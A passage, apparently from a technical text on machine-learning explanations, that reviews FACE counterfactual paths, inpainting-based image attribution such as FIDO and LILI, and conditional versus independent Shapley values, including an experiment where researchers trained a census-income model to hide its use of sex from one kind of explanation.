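With ε = 1.2, FACE does not connect A to F, because nobody in the data earns £30,000 without training. F has no other neighbours within 1.2 either, so no path reaches it. The steps A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E all have length 1. The model's prediction for D is not confident enough for D to be a target, so FACE returns E and the path A, B, C, D, E. E is 2.83 from A, further than F, and the path has length 4, but each step leads to a nearby training example.

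The chain would have a lower total weight than the direct jump even if the bank raised ε to 2, which would allow the jump. Suppose the estimated density is 0.4 at the midpoint of each step in the chain and 0.01 halfway between A and F. The chain's total weight is then 4 × (−ln 0.4) ≈ 3.7, while the jump's weight is 2 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 9.2.

However, the chain doesn't prove that A can become E. B, C and D are different people, and the data record where each of them stands, not how anyone moved. If employers train only people they have already promoted, the steps are in the wrong order, and the density of the region doesn't show this. Poyiadzi and colleagues left testing how well the suggested changes match real ones to future work.

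### Evidence for FACE

The published experiments illustrate the method more than they test it. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial two-dimensional data and ran all three versions of the graph with a confidence threshold of 0.75. FACE found no counterfactual with strict settings, a good one with looser settings, and a bad one with still looser settings. In the k-nearest-neighbour version, these settings were k = 2 and ε = 0.25, then k = 4 and ε = 0.35, then k = 10 and ε = 0.80. A user can see which result is good on a two-dimensional plot, but has to choose the settings without this check when the data have 50 features.

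Poyiadzi and colleagues also applied FACE to two images of a handwritten zero, with eight as the desired class and k = 50. Both paths consist entirely of real digits, passing through other zeros that change gradually until an eight appears. Two examples don't show how often this works, and they report no measurements for the digits. The digits are also unusually suitable because they are centred and similar in size, so it makes sense to compare them pixel by pixel.

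### Reducing the cost of the graph

A graph that stores a weight for every pair of examples needs memory proportional to the square of the number of examples. For 100,000 examples, that is almost 80 gigabytes, according to Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*. The graph needs this much memory only if nearly all pairs are connected. Linking each example to its 50 nearest neighbours would require about 5 million weights instead of 10 billion. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest using a sample of the data, which saves time and memory but makes the paths less accurate.

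*Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) introduces LocalFACE, a method that builds only the part of the graph that an explanation needs. It first moves from the input towards the desired class, at each step favouring close neighbours with high scores. Once it reaches a point classified with high confidence, it collects training examples from dense regions along the way, connects them and searches for the shortest path.

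Small and colleagues object that FACE's fixed limit on connection length, ε, cuts off people who resemble few others in the data. LocalFACE therefore allows long connections if the data along them are dense enough, though a density threshold can exclude the same people. One of its two weight formulas, as printed, multiplies length by density, so the path search favours the sparser of the permitted connections.

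They tested LocalFACE on a random forest that predicts whether an intensive-care patient is ready for discharge. It found a path for all 2,806 test patients, taking 0.45 seconds on average. For one patient with signs of fever, the path lowered the patient's temperature and blood bicarbonate and ended mechanical ventilation. Constructing this path used 1.69% of the training data. Another path included a shorter stay in intensive care, which is impossible once the days have passed. The study doesn't compare LocalFACE with FACE, and clinicians had not yet assessed whether the explanations were useful.

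Valero-Leal and colleagues fit a model of the data density p and then, without using a graph, search the whole input space for a counterfactual and up to three intermediate points, minimising the integral of −log p along the lines between them. The density model is either a normalizing flow or a Bayesian network. A normalizing flow is a neural network that reshapes a Gaussian into the data distribution through invertible steps. A Bayesian network specifies which variables each variable depends on directly, so an expert can inspect it.

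On 15 synthetic datasets with a known density, the flow version found paths that scored better than FACE's, even when FACE used the true density. The Bayesian-network version did not differ significantly from FACE overall, but it did better when the penalty for sparse regions was low and worse when the penalty was high. FACE could route paths through only 1,000 examples, while the new methods could place points anywhere, which probably explains part of their advantage.

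The freedom also removes the guarantee of realism, since the counterfactual is no longer a real example and how realistic it is depends on the quality of the density model. In a study of environmental quality in US counties, the Bayesian network fit the data considerably less well than the flow, with a mean log-likelihood of −137.89 compared with −98.93. This poorer fit was the trade-off for using a model that people can read.

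### What these methods require

The choice of distance can determine which counterfactual an applicant gets. In the loan example, if £10,000 had counted as much as two years of training, D would have been the nearest approved applicant instead of F. The data can't determine which scale is right. For texts, even if distance is computed from a network's representations, the nearest film review with the opposite prediction is likely to discuss a different film in different words, so it doesn't show which words to change. NICE is hard to apply here because the tenth word of one review has no counterpart in the other.

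FACE also needs enough examples to form a path. Alamgir and von Luxburg's proof for unweighted graphs assumes that every location has an example within a quarter of the distance at which two points are sure to be connected. The number of examples needed to meet this assumption grows rapidly with the dimension of the data. In sparse data, FACE may return nothing. A nearest unlike neighbour exists whenever the training set contains examples with each prediction, but in sparse data it may be too far away to be useful.

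Finally, the organisation needs permission to show real records. Returning the whole neighbour discloses someone's record, although Brughmans and colleagues write that counterfactuals let companies explain decisions without disclosing private data. Removing the name may not be enough to protect that person. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes linkage attacks, in which an attacker uses background knowledge to identify the person behind an anonymous record. LocalFACE reads fewer records, but its paths still pass through real ones.

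Artificial counterfactuals reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and Lautraite (2026) treat counterfactuals as synthetic data and try to infer from them whether a particular record was in the training set. Their attacks succeeded using only a set of counterfactuals, without access to the classifier.

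## Filling in removed image regions with a generative model

NICE can copy a salary from one applicant's record into another's, but a patch from one photograph rarely fits into another. For images, researchers instead use an inpainter, a generative model trained to fill holes with content that matches the surroundings. An attribution method can then remove part of an image and still give the classifier a complete, plausible picture. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduced FIDO, a method designed around an inpainter. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) added an inpainter to three existing methods.

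### Errors from grey, blurred and noisy patches

A grey patch can lower a classifier's score without hiding any of the object. Agarwal and Nguyen show a photograph of a freight car, which their classifier recognises with a probability of 83%. The probability falls to 39% when a grey square covers part of the car, and to 0.3% when grey shapes cover the background but leave the car visible. A method that measures importance by these drops will rate the background as more important than the car.

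One cause is that the grey shapes resemble other classes. Agarwal and Nguyen examined 100,000 partly grey images that LIME generated from 200 photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The classifier assigned about a fifth of them to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). When an inpainter filled the same regions, the predictions spread almost evenly over the classes.

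*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan in which a classifier correctly detects a tumour. When black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier predicts "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. Predictions shifted towards "healthy" across many scans, so averaging over more masks wouldn't cancel the error.

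Blurring has the opposite fault of leaving too much information. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire images, the average probability of the correct class was still 32%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. A plain colour can also fail to hide an object. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight ways of choosing the replacement colour for a picture of a band-aid, and none of the resulting explanations ranked the band-aid first. The colour may be too close to the original, or the outline of the patch may reveal what it covers.

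Agarwal and Nguyen also compared fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They cut out each bird, filled the hole and gave the result to a classifier that had recognised 92.3% of the originals. It still recognised 26.4% of the birds after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after filling with noise. They conclude that inpainting removes a bird more effectively than blur or grey does. Noise scores even better, but the measure is limited because a wrong prediction on a noisy image may mean either that the bird is gone or that the noise itself changed the prediction. The 8.9% still recognised after inpainting are not necessarily failures of the inpainter, since a background of reeds and water can be real evidence for a particular species.

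### Averaging over plausible replacements

Let r be the removed region, xᵣ its pixels and x₋ᵣ the rest of the image. The probability of class c when the region is unknown is

p(c | x₋ᵣ) = E[ p(c | x₋ᵣ, xᵣ) ], with xᵣ drawn from p(xᵣ | x₋ᵣ).

Marginalisation fills the removed region in every way that the rest of the picture allows and averages the classifier's outputs, weighting each version by how likely it is. Nobody knows the conditional distribution p(xᵣ | x₋ᵣ) for photographs, so Chang and colleagues replace it with the distribution of an inpainter's outputs.

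Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.95 for "dog", and we remove the head. Based on the rest of the picture, a generative model fills the gap with a similar head with probability 0.5, a head turned away with probability 0.3, or a bush in front of the head with probability 0.2 (the numbers are invented). The classifier's outputs for these three pictures are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.70, so the importance of the head is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. If we instead cover the head with a grey square and the output falls to 0.10, the same subtraction gives an importance of 0.85.

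The formula uses an average over possible fills, but a method that fills each hole only once uses a single draw. In the example, this would make the head's importance 0.05, 0.25 or 0.75, depending on which fill was drawn. An inpainter that always returns the same fill for a given hole makes the result repeatable, but not a better estimate of the average.

In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues applied the formula to one small patch at a time. This is slow, and it misses cases where two distant patches matter together. FIDO searches over all the pixels at once.

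### How FIDO finds the important region

FIDO uses a mask z with one entry per pixel. If zᵤ = 1, pixel u keeps its original value, and if zᵤ = 0, the inpainter replaces it. The classifier receives the composite image

φ(x, z) = z · x + (1 − z) · x̂,

where x̂ is the inpainter's output and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The score s of the composite is the log-odds of the class, log p − log(1 − p).

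There are two ways to define an important region, both of which come from earlier work by Dabkowski and Gal. The deletion objective looks for the smallest region whose replacement makes the score fall as far as possible. The preservation objective looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the inpainter replaces everything else. As quantities to minimise, they are

- deletion: E[ s(φ(x, z)) + λ · (number of replaced pixels) ]
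- preservation: E[ −s(φ(x, z)) + λ · (number of kept pixels) ]

Chang and colleagues print the two penalties the other way round, which doesn't fit their definition of the mask because the deletion objective would then reward replacing the entire image. They mostly set λ to 0.001, so keeping 1,000 more pixels is worthwhile only if it raises the log-odds by at least 1, equivalent to raising a probability from 50% to 73%.

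An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible masks, so FIDO doesn't search for a single best mask directly. It gives each pixel a probability θᵤ of being kept and adjusts these probabilities:

1. Set every θᵤ to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks, deciding independently for each pixel whether to keep it.
3. Fill the holes in each masked image with the inpainter, and compute the classifier's score.
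4. Change θ in the direction that lowers the chosen objective.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 batches.

Under the preservation objective, the final θ is the attribution, because important pixels end up with a high probability of being kept. Step 4 needs a gradient, but a choice between 0 and 1 doesn't have one. Chang and colleagues therefore use the Concrete distribution, which replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep, smooth curve. This makes the gradient slightly biased. The classifier has to be differentiable too. To avoid speckled maps, they optimise a coarser 56 × 56 grid, enlarge it to the size of the image and penalise differences between neighbouring cells. One image takes about a minute on a GPU.

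The masks need to be all-or-nothing because an inpainter requires a definite set of missing pixels to fill in. Meaningful perturbation, an earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi, can mix each pixel with a blurred copy, so no pixel is clearly missing. Chang and colleagues tried to add an inpainter to it by treating every pixel beyond a threshold as missing. The results depended heavily on the threshold, and even the best result was much worse than FIDO's on their main measure.

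### FIDO's results

The main measure is the saliency metric. It takes the smallest rectangle around the highlighted pixels, enlarges this part of the image to full size and runs the classifier on it. If the rectangle covers a share a of the image and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of p, the score is

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p),

where lower is better. A rectangle that covers 20% of the image and yields a probability of 80% scores log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. Localisation error, the other measure, is the share of images in which the rectangle doesn't match the box that a person drew around the object. A match requires the area the two boxes share to be more than half of the area they cover together.

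Chang and colleagues tested six ways of filling removed regions with the preservation objective on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The strongest is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

| Fill | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the training images | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blurred copy | 0.766 | 51.6% |
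| Random colour with noise | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of the remaining pixels nearby | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| VAE trained to complete images | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| GAN trained to complete images | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The saliency metric improves steadily as the fills become more realistic, and FIDO with the GAN scores better than any other method in the comparison. The scale is easy to misread, because a score of −0.021 corresponds to a rectangle that covers 40% of the image and yields a probability of only 41%. With the VAE, FIDO ties with GradCAM, which combines a network's internal activations with gradients and needs much less computation. Both do slightly worse than a fixed-size box in the centre of every image, which scores 0.414.

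The GAN version has the highest localisation error of the six, at 57.0%. The error is 41.9% for GradCAM, 46.9% for the central box and 59.7% for a box around the whole image. Chang and colleagues reply that a classifier may need only a bird's head, so highlighting a small region is not a mistake even if the human-drawn box contains the whole bird. That is a good reason to distrust the measure, but it also means that the localisation results can't show whether FIDO highlights the pixels the classifier depends on.

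The comparison was also uneven because Chang and colleagues chose the threshold for GradCAM's heat maps to minimise localisation error but fixed FIDO's at 0.5. When Agarwal and Nguyen tuned the threshold for every method, on 2,000 images that their classifier got right, FIDO's error was 27.9%. These images were easier as well, since a box around the whole image had an error of about 39%.

In another test, Chang and colleagues replaced pixels in order of importance and counted how many it took to lower the score. FIDO with the GAN needed the fewest, but it had an advantage because the same GAN supplied the replacements. The versions that used the VAE or the average of nearby pixels didn't have this advantage, and they still did better than those that used blur, noise or a fixed colour.

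### Adding an inpainter to older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen left most of each method unchanged and replaced its fill with the output of DeepFill-v1, the same GAN that FIDO uses.

The sliding-patch method moves a square of 29 × 29 pixels across the image, three pixels at a time, and records how much the probability falls at each of 4,356 positions. LIME divides the image into about 50 patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and removes a random set of them 1,000 times. In both methods, the inpainter fills the removed area, which would otherwise be grey.

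Agarwal and Nguyen found that the optimisation in meaningful perturbation was too unstable to benefit from an inpainter, so they built a simpler version, MP2. It starts with nothing removed and repeatedly adds the two cells with the largest gradients to the mask, stopping when the class probability reaches the level of random guessing. MP2 fills the removed cells with blur, and MP2-G fills them with the inpainter.

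The deletion metric in the table below sets pixels to zero in order of importance and measures the area under the probability curve as the probability falls. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | Localisation error, original fill | Localisation error, inpainter | Deletion metric, original fill | Deletion metric, inpainter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
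| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

For MP2, the inpainter improved localisation by about seven images out of 2,000. The simpler optimisation reduced the error far more, from the original meaningful perturbation's 29.35%. Deletion scores improved by 11% to 14%. Agarwal and Nguyen write that MP2-G did best on this metric, but in their results LIME with an inpainter did best on photographs of both objects and scenes.

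The deletion metric also has a problem. It sets pixels to zero, so it tests the explanations on the kind of unrealistic image that the inpainter is meant to avoid. One advantage is that this avoids the bias towards the inpainter's own explanations that could arise if it also filled in the test images. But a pixel can get a good deletion score because blanking it out creates a misleading pattern.

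In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods with the deletion metric on over 2,000 images, and the ranking changed with the fill. They also prove that, for a linear classifier, the best possible attribution is each feature multiplied by its gradient when the fill is zeros, but the gradient alone when the fill is added uniform noise. Fills that removed more information also moved images further from the training data, and an inpainter did not resolve this trade-off.

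Agarwal and Nguyen also report that inpainting makes explanations vary less when the settings change. With 50 superpixels, the similarity between LIME heat maps from different random samples rose from 0.55 to 0.65, where 1 means identical. Lindl and colleagues found the opposite when they explained each of 100 images ten times and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed. Agreement was 0.889 for ordinary LIME and 0.723 for LIME with DeepFill. Their ordinary LIME filled each removed superpixel with its average colour instead of a uniform grey, which may explain part of the difference. They also suggest that inpainting is less consistent because the fill for one superpixel depends on which others are missing, whereas the average colour is always the same.

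### Whether to delete the object or preserve it

Chang and colleagues chose preservation because deletion produced more stray highlights. Raising the score of any of the other 999 classes can lower the score of the target class, and adversarial examples show that small, meaningless changes can do this. Keeping one particular class likely by accident is harder.

Agarwal and Nguyen object that the inpainter is not trained for preservation. DeepFill learned to fill a hole using the picture around it. Deletion is the same task, since the hole is where the object was. With preservation, only the object remains, and the inpainter has to produce the whole background from it. When they tried this on 50 bird photographs, the inpainter put feathers and beaks in the background, whereas removing the birds gave realistic scenes.

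This also casts doubt on FIDO's small highlighted regions. If FIDO keeps only a bird's head and the inpainter adds feathers around it, the classifier may recognise the bird partly from those feathers, so the head seems sufficient when it isn't. The better an inpainter is at completing an object from a fragment, the less of the image FIDO needs to keep to preserve the classification. A compact map may therefore partly reflect what the inpainter has learned about birds rather than what the classifier uses to recognise them.

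Agarwal and Nguyen cite MP2-G's lower error (24.03%, against 27.9% for FIDO) as confirmation that deletion is the better objective, but the two methods also differ in search method and mask resolution. MP2 with a simple blur had an error of 24.4%, so the inpainter can't be the main reason for the gap. A fair test would run one search method with both objectives and the same inpainter. Chang and colleagues did this, but only for a few images judged by eye.

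The case for deletion is stronger when the replacement is well defined. *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020) looks for the smallest region of a medical image that an inpainter must replace with healthy tissue to lower the classifier's score. It attributes implausible results in earlier work to filling large areas irrelevant to the classification, which preservation can't avoid. The two objectives can also be combined, as in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), which gives a general formula that adds a deletion term and a preservation term with adjustable weights.

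### When the inpainter restores what was removed

Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainter that handles large holes better, and called the result LILI. In one photograph, they removed a superpixel containing three rose hips, but its border had missed thin strips of red at the edges, which were enough for LaMa to paint the rose hips back in. The classifier's confidence barely changed, so the rose hips would have seemed unimportant.

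Their solution is to widen each hole by a few pixels. Widening by eight pixels removed the rose hips and made the confidence drop sharply. Across 100 images, however, a margin of three pixels gave the best average on the saliency metric, −1.82 compared with −1.63 for ordinary LIME. These figures use the best threshold for each image, so they aren't comparable with FIDO's. A wider margin also cuts into neighbouring superpixels, which makes their effects harder to separate.

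LaMa's fill was correct in one sense, because rose hips are the most probable content inside a ring of red edges, and the marginalisation formula gives the most probable content the most weight. As with the two thermometers, removing a feature that the context repeats changes nothing. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them. If we remove one patch of snow, a good inpainter fills the hole with snow, and the patch gets no credit. We would have to remove all the snow at once to reveal the classifier's mistake, and even then the inpainter may add snow because the wolf makes it likely.

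This complicates the usual measure of realism, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's representations for two sets of images. Lindl and colleagues measured the distance between 10,000 photographs and their altered copies as 6.7 with LaMa, 30.5 with average colours and 56.5 with DeepFill. But a low distance is good only if the removed content is gone, because an inpainter that restored every photograph perfectly would have a distance near zero and be useless for attribution.

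Surprisingly, the images inpainted with DeepFill came out less realistic than images with patches of plain colour. Lindl and colleagues used a different implementation from Agarwal and Nguyen, who had a version trained on the same dataset as each of their classifiers. An inpainter has to be trained on images similar to the ones it fills. One trained on holiday photographs can't be expected to produce plausible lung tissue, and its errors would be off-manifold inputs, like grey squares but harder to notice. The match doesn't have to be exact, since LaMa was trained on pictures of places and celebrities' faces and still worked on ImageNet.

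### Diffusion inpainters in 2025 and 2026

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used example, can also fill a hole in an image according to a text prompt. The results look better than those of older inpainters but take longer. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites five days on one GPU for 50,000 images, or almost nine seconds each. At that speed, the 1,000 images for one LIME explanation would take 2.4 hours. LILI takes about 12 seconds per explanation, though faster diffusion models would narrow the gap. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa over diffusion for its speed.

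Aghakishiyeva and colleagues reduce the computation by making only a few targeted changes to each image. They studied a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs of an Alaskan bay. When they replaced the seals with ice or water in 44 images, detections disappeared in 36. They infer that the detector relies on the seals' shape, but removing a whole seal also removes its colour and texture, so the test can't separate the effects of the three. Putting the original seals on new backgrounds was more informative. This stopped detection in only 42 of 660 composites, which is evidence that the detector rarely needs ice or water around a seal.

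Their attempt to turn seals into boats shows how a diffusion model can fail. In 24 of the 44 images, Stable Diffusion removed the seal without adding a boat. The detector labelled half of the 20 plausible boats as seals. In some cases, two fills that looked alike led to opposite results, one with no detection and the other with a confidence of 0.45. An explanation based on a single fill could therefore depend on the random seed.

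Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use Stable Diffusion to test attributions rather than to produce them. They take the classifier's second choice for an image, such as "wolf" for a picture of a husky, and use Stable Diffusion to paint a wolf over the patches that an attribution ranks highest. The result counts in the attribution's favour only if the prediction changes to "wolf". A change to an unrelated class, such as "jigsaw puzzle" after a patch is painted grey, would not count.

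On three older networks, this test separated real attributions from random ones better than deleting, blurring or averaging pixels did. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network that is less sensitive to unnatural images, it was no better than blurring. The test also works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, which were 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 for two of the networks. Cohen and colleagues never replace more than half of an image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often adds a second object.

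The prompt also changes what is being measured. Marginalisation fills the hole with what would probably be there, whereas the result of this test depends on whether the hole is a good place to paint a wolf. It is easier to paint one in a large connected region than in scattered pixels, even if the classifier had ignored that region. Cohen and colleagues' test favours methods with compact maps, such as GradCAM, over SmoothGrad, whose maps are scattered. They attribute SmoothGrad's success in older tests to unrealistic images, but part of its poor result here may come from the inpainter's need for a connected hole.

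Sridhar and colleagues question whether a generative model is worth using, since it takes a lot of computation and can add artefacts of its own. They keep the black patches and correct the classifier's output. Their correction multiplies the vector of class scores by a matrix and adds a constant vector, both fitted so that predictions on masked images match those on the complete ones. This takes little computation and doesn't need access to the network's internals. On brain scans, it improved explanations from both LIME and SHAP. The correction can undo a general shift towards "healthy". But because it uses only the class scores, it can't distinguish two masked scans with the same scores, even if the patches hid a tumour in one and empty background in the other.

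## Shapley values computed from realistic replacements

A method that uses realistic replacements has to remove redundant features, such as patches of snow, in groups as well as one at a time. Ten features form 1,024 groups, so the method also needs a rule for combining the groups' effects into one number per feature. One such rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. It doesn't specify what should replace the missing features, and researchers still disagree about whether the replacements should be realistic.

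### Dividing a prediction among the features

Let v(S) be the classifier's score when only the features in the set S are known. With n features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. One can get the same number by revealing the features one at a time in a random order, recording how much the score changes when feature i appears, and averaging over all orders. With three features, feature 1 comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. It follows only feature 2 in a sixth of them and only feature 3 in the remaining sixth.

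Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that only this rule satisfies together:

- The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.
- Two features that contribute equally to every set get the same value.
- A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- If v is the sum of two functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values for the two.

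Exact calculation requires v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets, which becomes impractical beyond about ten features. Kernel SHAP, the usual shortcut, computes v(S) for only a sample of the sets and estimates the Shapley values from these by weighted least squares.

### Independent and conditional replacements

Write x_S for the known features of the input and x′ for the replacements. There are two common definitions of v:

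- independent: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, x′) ], with x′ drawn from the data regardless of x_S
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, x′) ], with x′ drawn from p(x′ | x_S)

Researchers also call the independent version marginal, interventional or off-manifold, and the conditional version observational or on-manifold. The conditional version applies the marginalisation formula for images to every set of features instead of to one region.

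According to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026), the popular software package shap mainly estimates the independent version, while shapr estimates the conditional one. The conditional version is harder to compute because it requires estimating a separate distribution from the data for every set of known features.

### Weighting similar training examples

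Aas and colleagues, who created shapr, estimate the conditional version by borrowing the missing values from training examples that resemble the input. For each set S, the method works as follows:

1. Measure the distance D from the input to every training example, using only the features in S. The distance takes account of each feature's spread and of the correlations between features, and it is divided by √|S|.
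2. Give each training example the weight w = exp(−D² / 2σ²).
3. Keep the examples with the largest weights, for instance enough of them to make up 90% of the total.
4. For each of these examples, combine its values for the missing features with the input's values for the known ones, and run the classifier on the result.
5. Take the weighted average of the outputs as v(S).

The constant σ controls how similar an example must be to count towards the average. If σ is small, a few close matches determine the average, so the estimate is noisy. If it is large, dissimilar examples count too, and the method approaches ordinary Kernel SHAP as σ grows without limit. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses a simpler version of this idea, taking the k nearest neighbours in the known features.

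Each input to the classifier still combines features from two data points, as in NICE, but the two points agree closely on the known features if the data contain a good match. Good matches become rarer as the number of known features grows. Aas and colleagues found that the method worked very well when few features were known, but fitting a multivariate Gaussian to the data worked better for larger sets. A Gaussian has a simple formula for its conditional distributions, so it doesn't need close matches. They therefore also tried using similar examples for sets of up to three known features and the Gaussian for larger sets.

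In a simulation with ten skewed features and a known distribution, the average error of the Shapley values was 1.182 for ordinary Kernel SHAP, 0.377 for the Gaussian method, 0.307 for similar examples and 0.199 for the combination. Tree SHAP, a variant for decision trees that is supposed to handle some dependence, had an average error of 1.181. These errors measure the distance from the exact conditional values, so they show which method best estimates the conditional version, but not whether that version is the right one to use.

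The choice also made a large difference on real data. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk most according to the combined method and lowered it most according to ordinary Kernel SHAP.

### A VAE with a masked encoder

Frye and colleagues replaced the search for similar examples with a generative model. To a VAE with encoder q(z|x) and decoder p(x|z), they added a masked encoder r(z|x_S) that receives only the known features. In place of each missing feature, it receives −1, a value that never occurs in their data. Training minimises

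reconstruction error + KL(q(z|x) ‖ r(z|x_S)) + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first KL term makes the masked encoder's output for the partial input resemble the ordinary encoder's output for the complete input. The second is the usual VAE penalty, weighted by a constant β.

To estimate v(S), one gives the known features to the masked encoder, draws a latent vector z from its output and decodes z to get values for the missing features. One then runs the classifier on the completed input and averages its outputs over many draws. If the known features fit several completions, different draws of z can produce different ones.

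The decoder outputs a separate distribution for each feature. This can be a Gaussian for a measurement or a list of probabilities for a categorical feature, so the method can handle census columns such as sex. Training the VAE doesn't involve the classifier, so the same VAE can be used for every classifier that uses the same data.

### A surrogate that predicts the average directly

Shapley values need only the average output v(S), not the completed inputs. Frye and colleagues' other method therefore trains a network g, called a surrogate, to predict this average from the known features. It minimises

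E[ (f(x) − g(x_S))² ],

where x is a complete training example and S is a random set of features, drawn with the probabilities in the Shapley formula. Many examples can share the same known features and still have different scores f(x). The single prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of those scores, which is the conditional v(S).

The surrogate needs no decoder to generate plausible inputs, which makes the approach attractive for data that are hard to generate. The classifier f only processes complete, real examples, so it never receives unrealistic inputs. The surrogate does receive inputs with gaps, but it was trained on them, much as Steerling-8B was trained on texts with markers in place of words.

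The surrogate approach has two disadvantages. Each new classifier needs its own surrogate, and there are no completed inputs to inspect. A person can see when a VAE has produced a poor digit, but a surrogate outputs only numbers, so its errors are harder to spot.

Frye and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets by the mean squared difference between f(x) and the estimate of v(S):

| Dataset | Independent replacements | VAE | Surrogate |
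|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't score zero, because the known features don't fully determine f(x). The drug data are the only real dataset for which Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible score, which was 0.0436. The data have only ten binary features, so for any set of known answers there were enough people with exactly those answers to sample from. This doesn't work for text, where most long contexts occur only once. Subtracting the lowest possible score from each method's score leaves the squared error in v(S), which is 0.0198 for independent replacements, 0.0100 for the VAE and 0.0005 for the surrogate.

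Training optimises the surrogate for this measure, so we would expect it to score best. The comparison is still informative because the scores come from held-out data and differ from the true squared error only by a constant. That constant is unknown for the digits, so we can't tell how close 0.0121 is to the best possible result. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the VAE to reach the same precision.

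### Outliers and a model that hides its use of sex

To show that independent replacements can give wrong explanations, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the other number. An isolation forest, which detects outliers by how easily random splits separate a point from the rest, classified every point correctly.

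Such a point is an outlier because of its first five features, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if those features didn't have the five largest Shapley values. With independent replacements, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The conditional version was wrong far less often, but the test conditions were ideal for it because Frye and colleagues sampled from the distribution that had generated the data and didn't have to estimate it.

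The errors arise because splicing creates new outliers. If the known features are all near 0 and the replacements come from a point whose features are near 1, the mixture looks like an outlier before the five unusual features have been revealed. Someone who gets an alert from an outlier detector wants to know what is odd about this particular point. Attributing the alert to the seventh feature doesn't explain that, even though the forest does react to such mixtures, as a defender of independent replacements could point out.

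In the census experiment, Frye and colleagues deliberately concealed a network's reliance on a person's sex. They first trained the network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 from 13 features, including sex. They then continued training with an extra penalty on any change in the output when sex was switched and everything else stayed the same. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate.

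They explained both networks with global Shapley values, which average a feature's Shapley value for the correct class over the dataset and measure how much of the model's accuracy is due to that feature. The value for sex fell to zero in the altered network with independent replacements, but was similar in both networks with conditional ones. If the other columns reveal a person's sex, a network can learn to rely on those columns instead and still make nearly all the same predictions. Independent replacements don't detect this, because the network no longer uses the sex column itself.

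In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features in the drug data, then calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. The results matched the conditional values for a single forest trained on all ten features. A feature's conditional value therefore reflects how well it predicts the label, at least when the model is good, but doesn't show whether the model uses that feature.

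### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Let x₁ be a fair coin toss, coded 0 or 1, and let x₂ be an exact copy of it. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. To explain the prediction at (1, 1), we need four values of v:

| Known features | Independent v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

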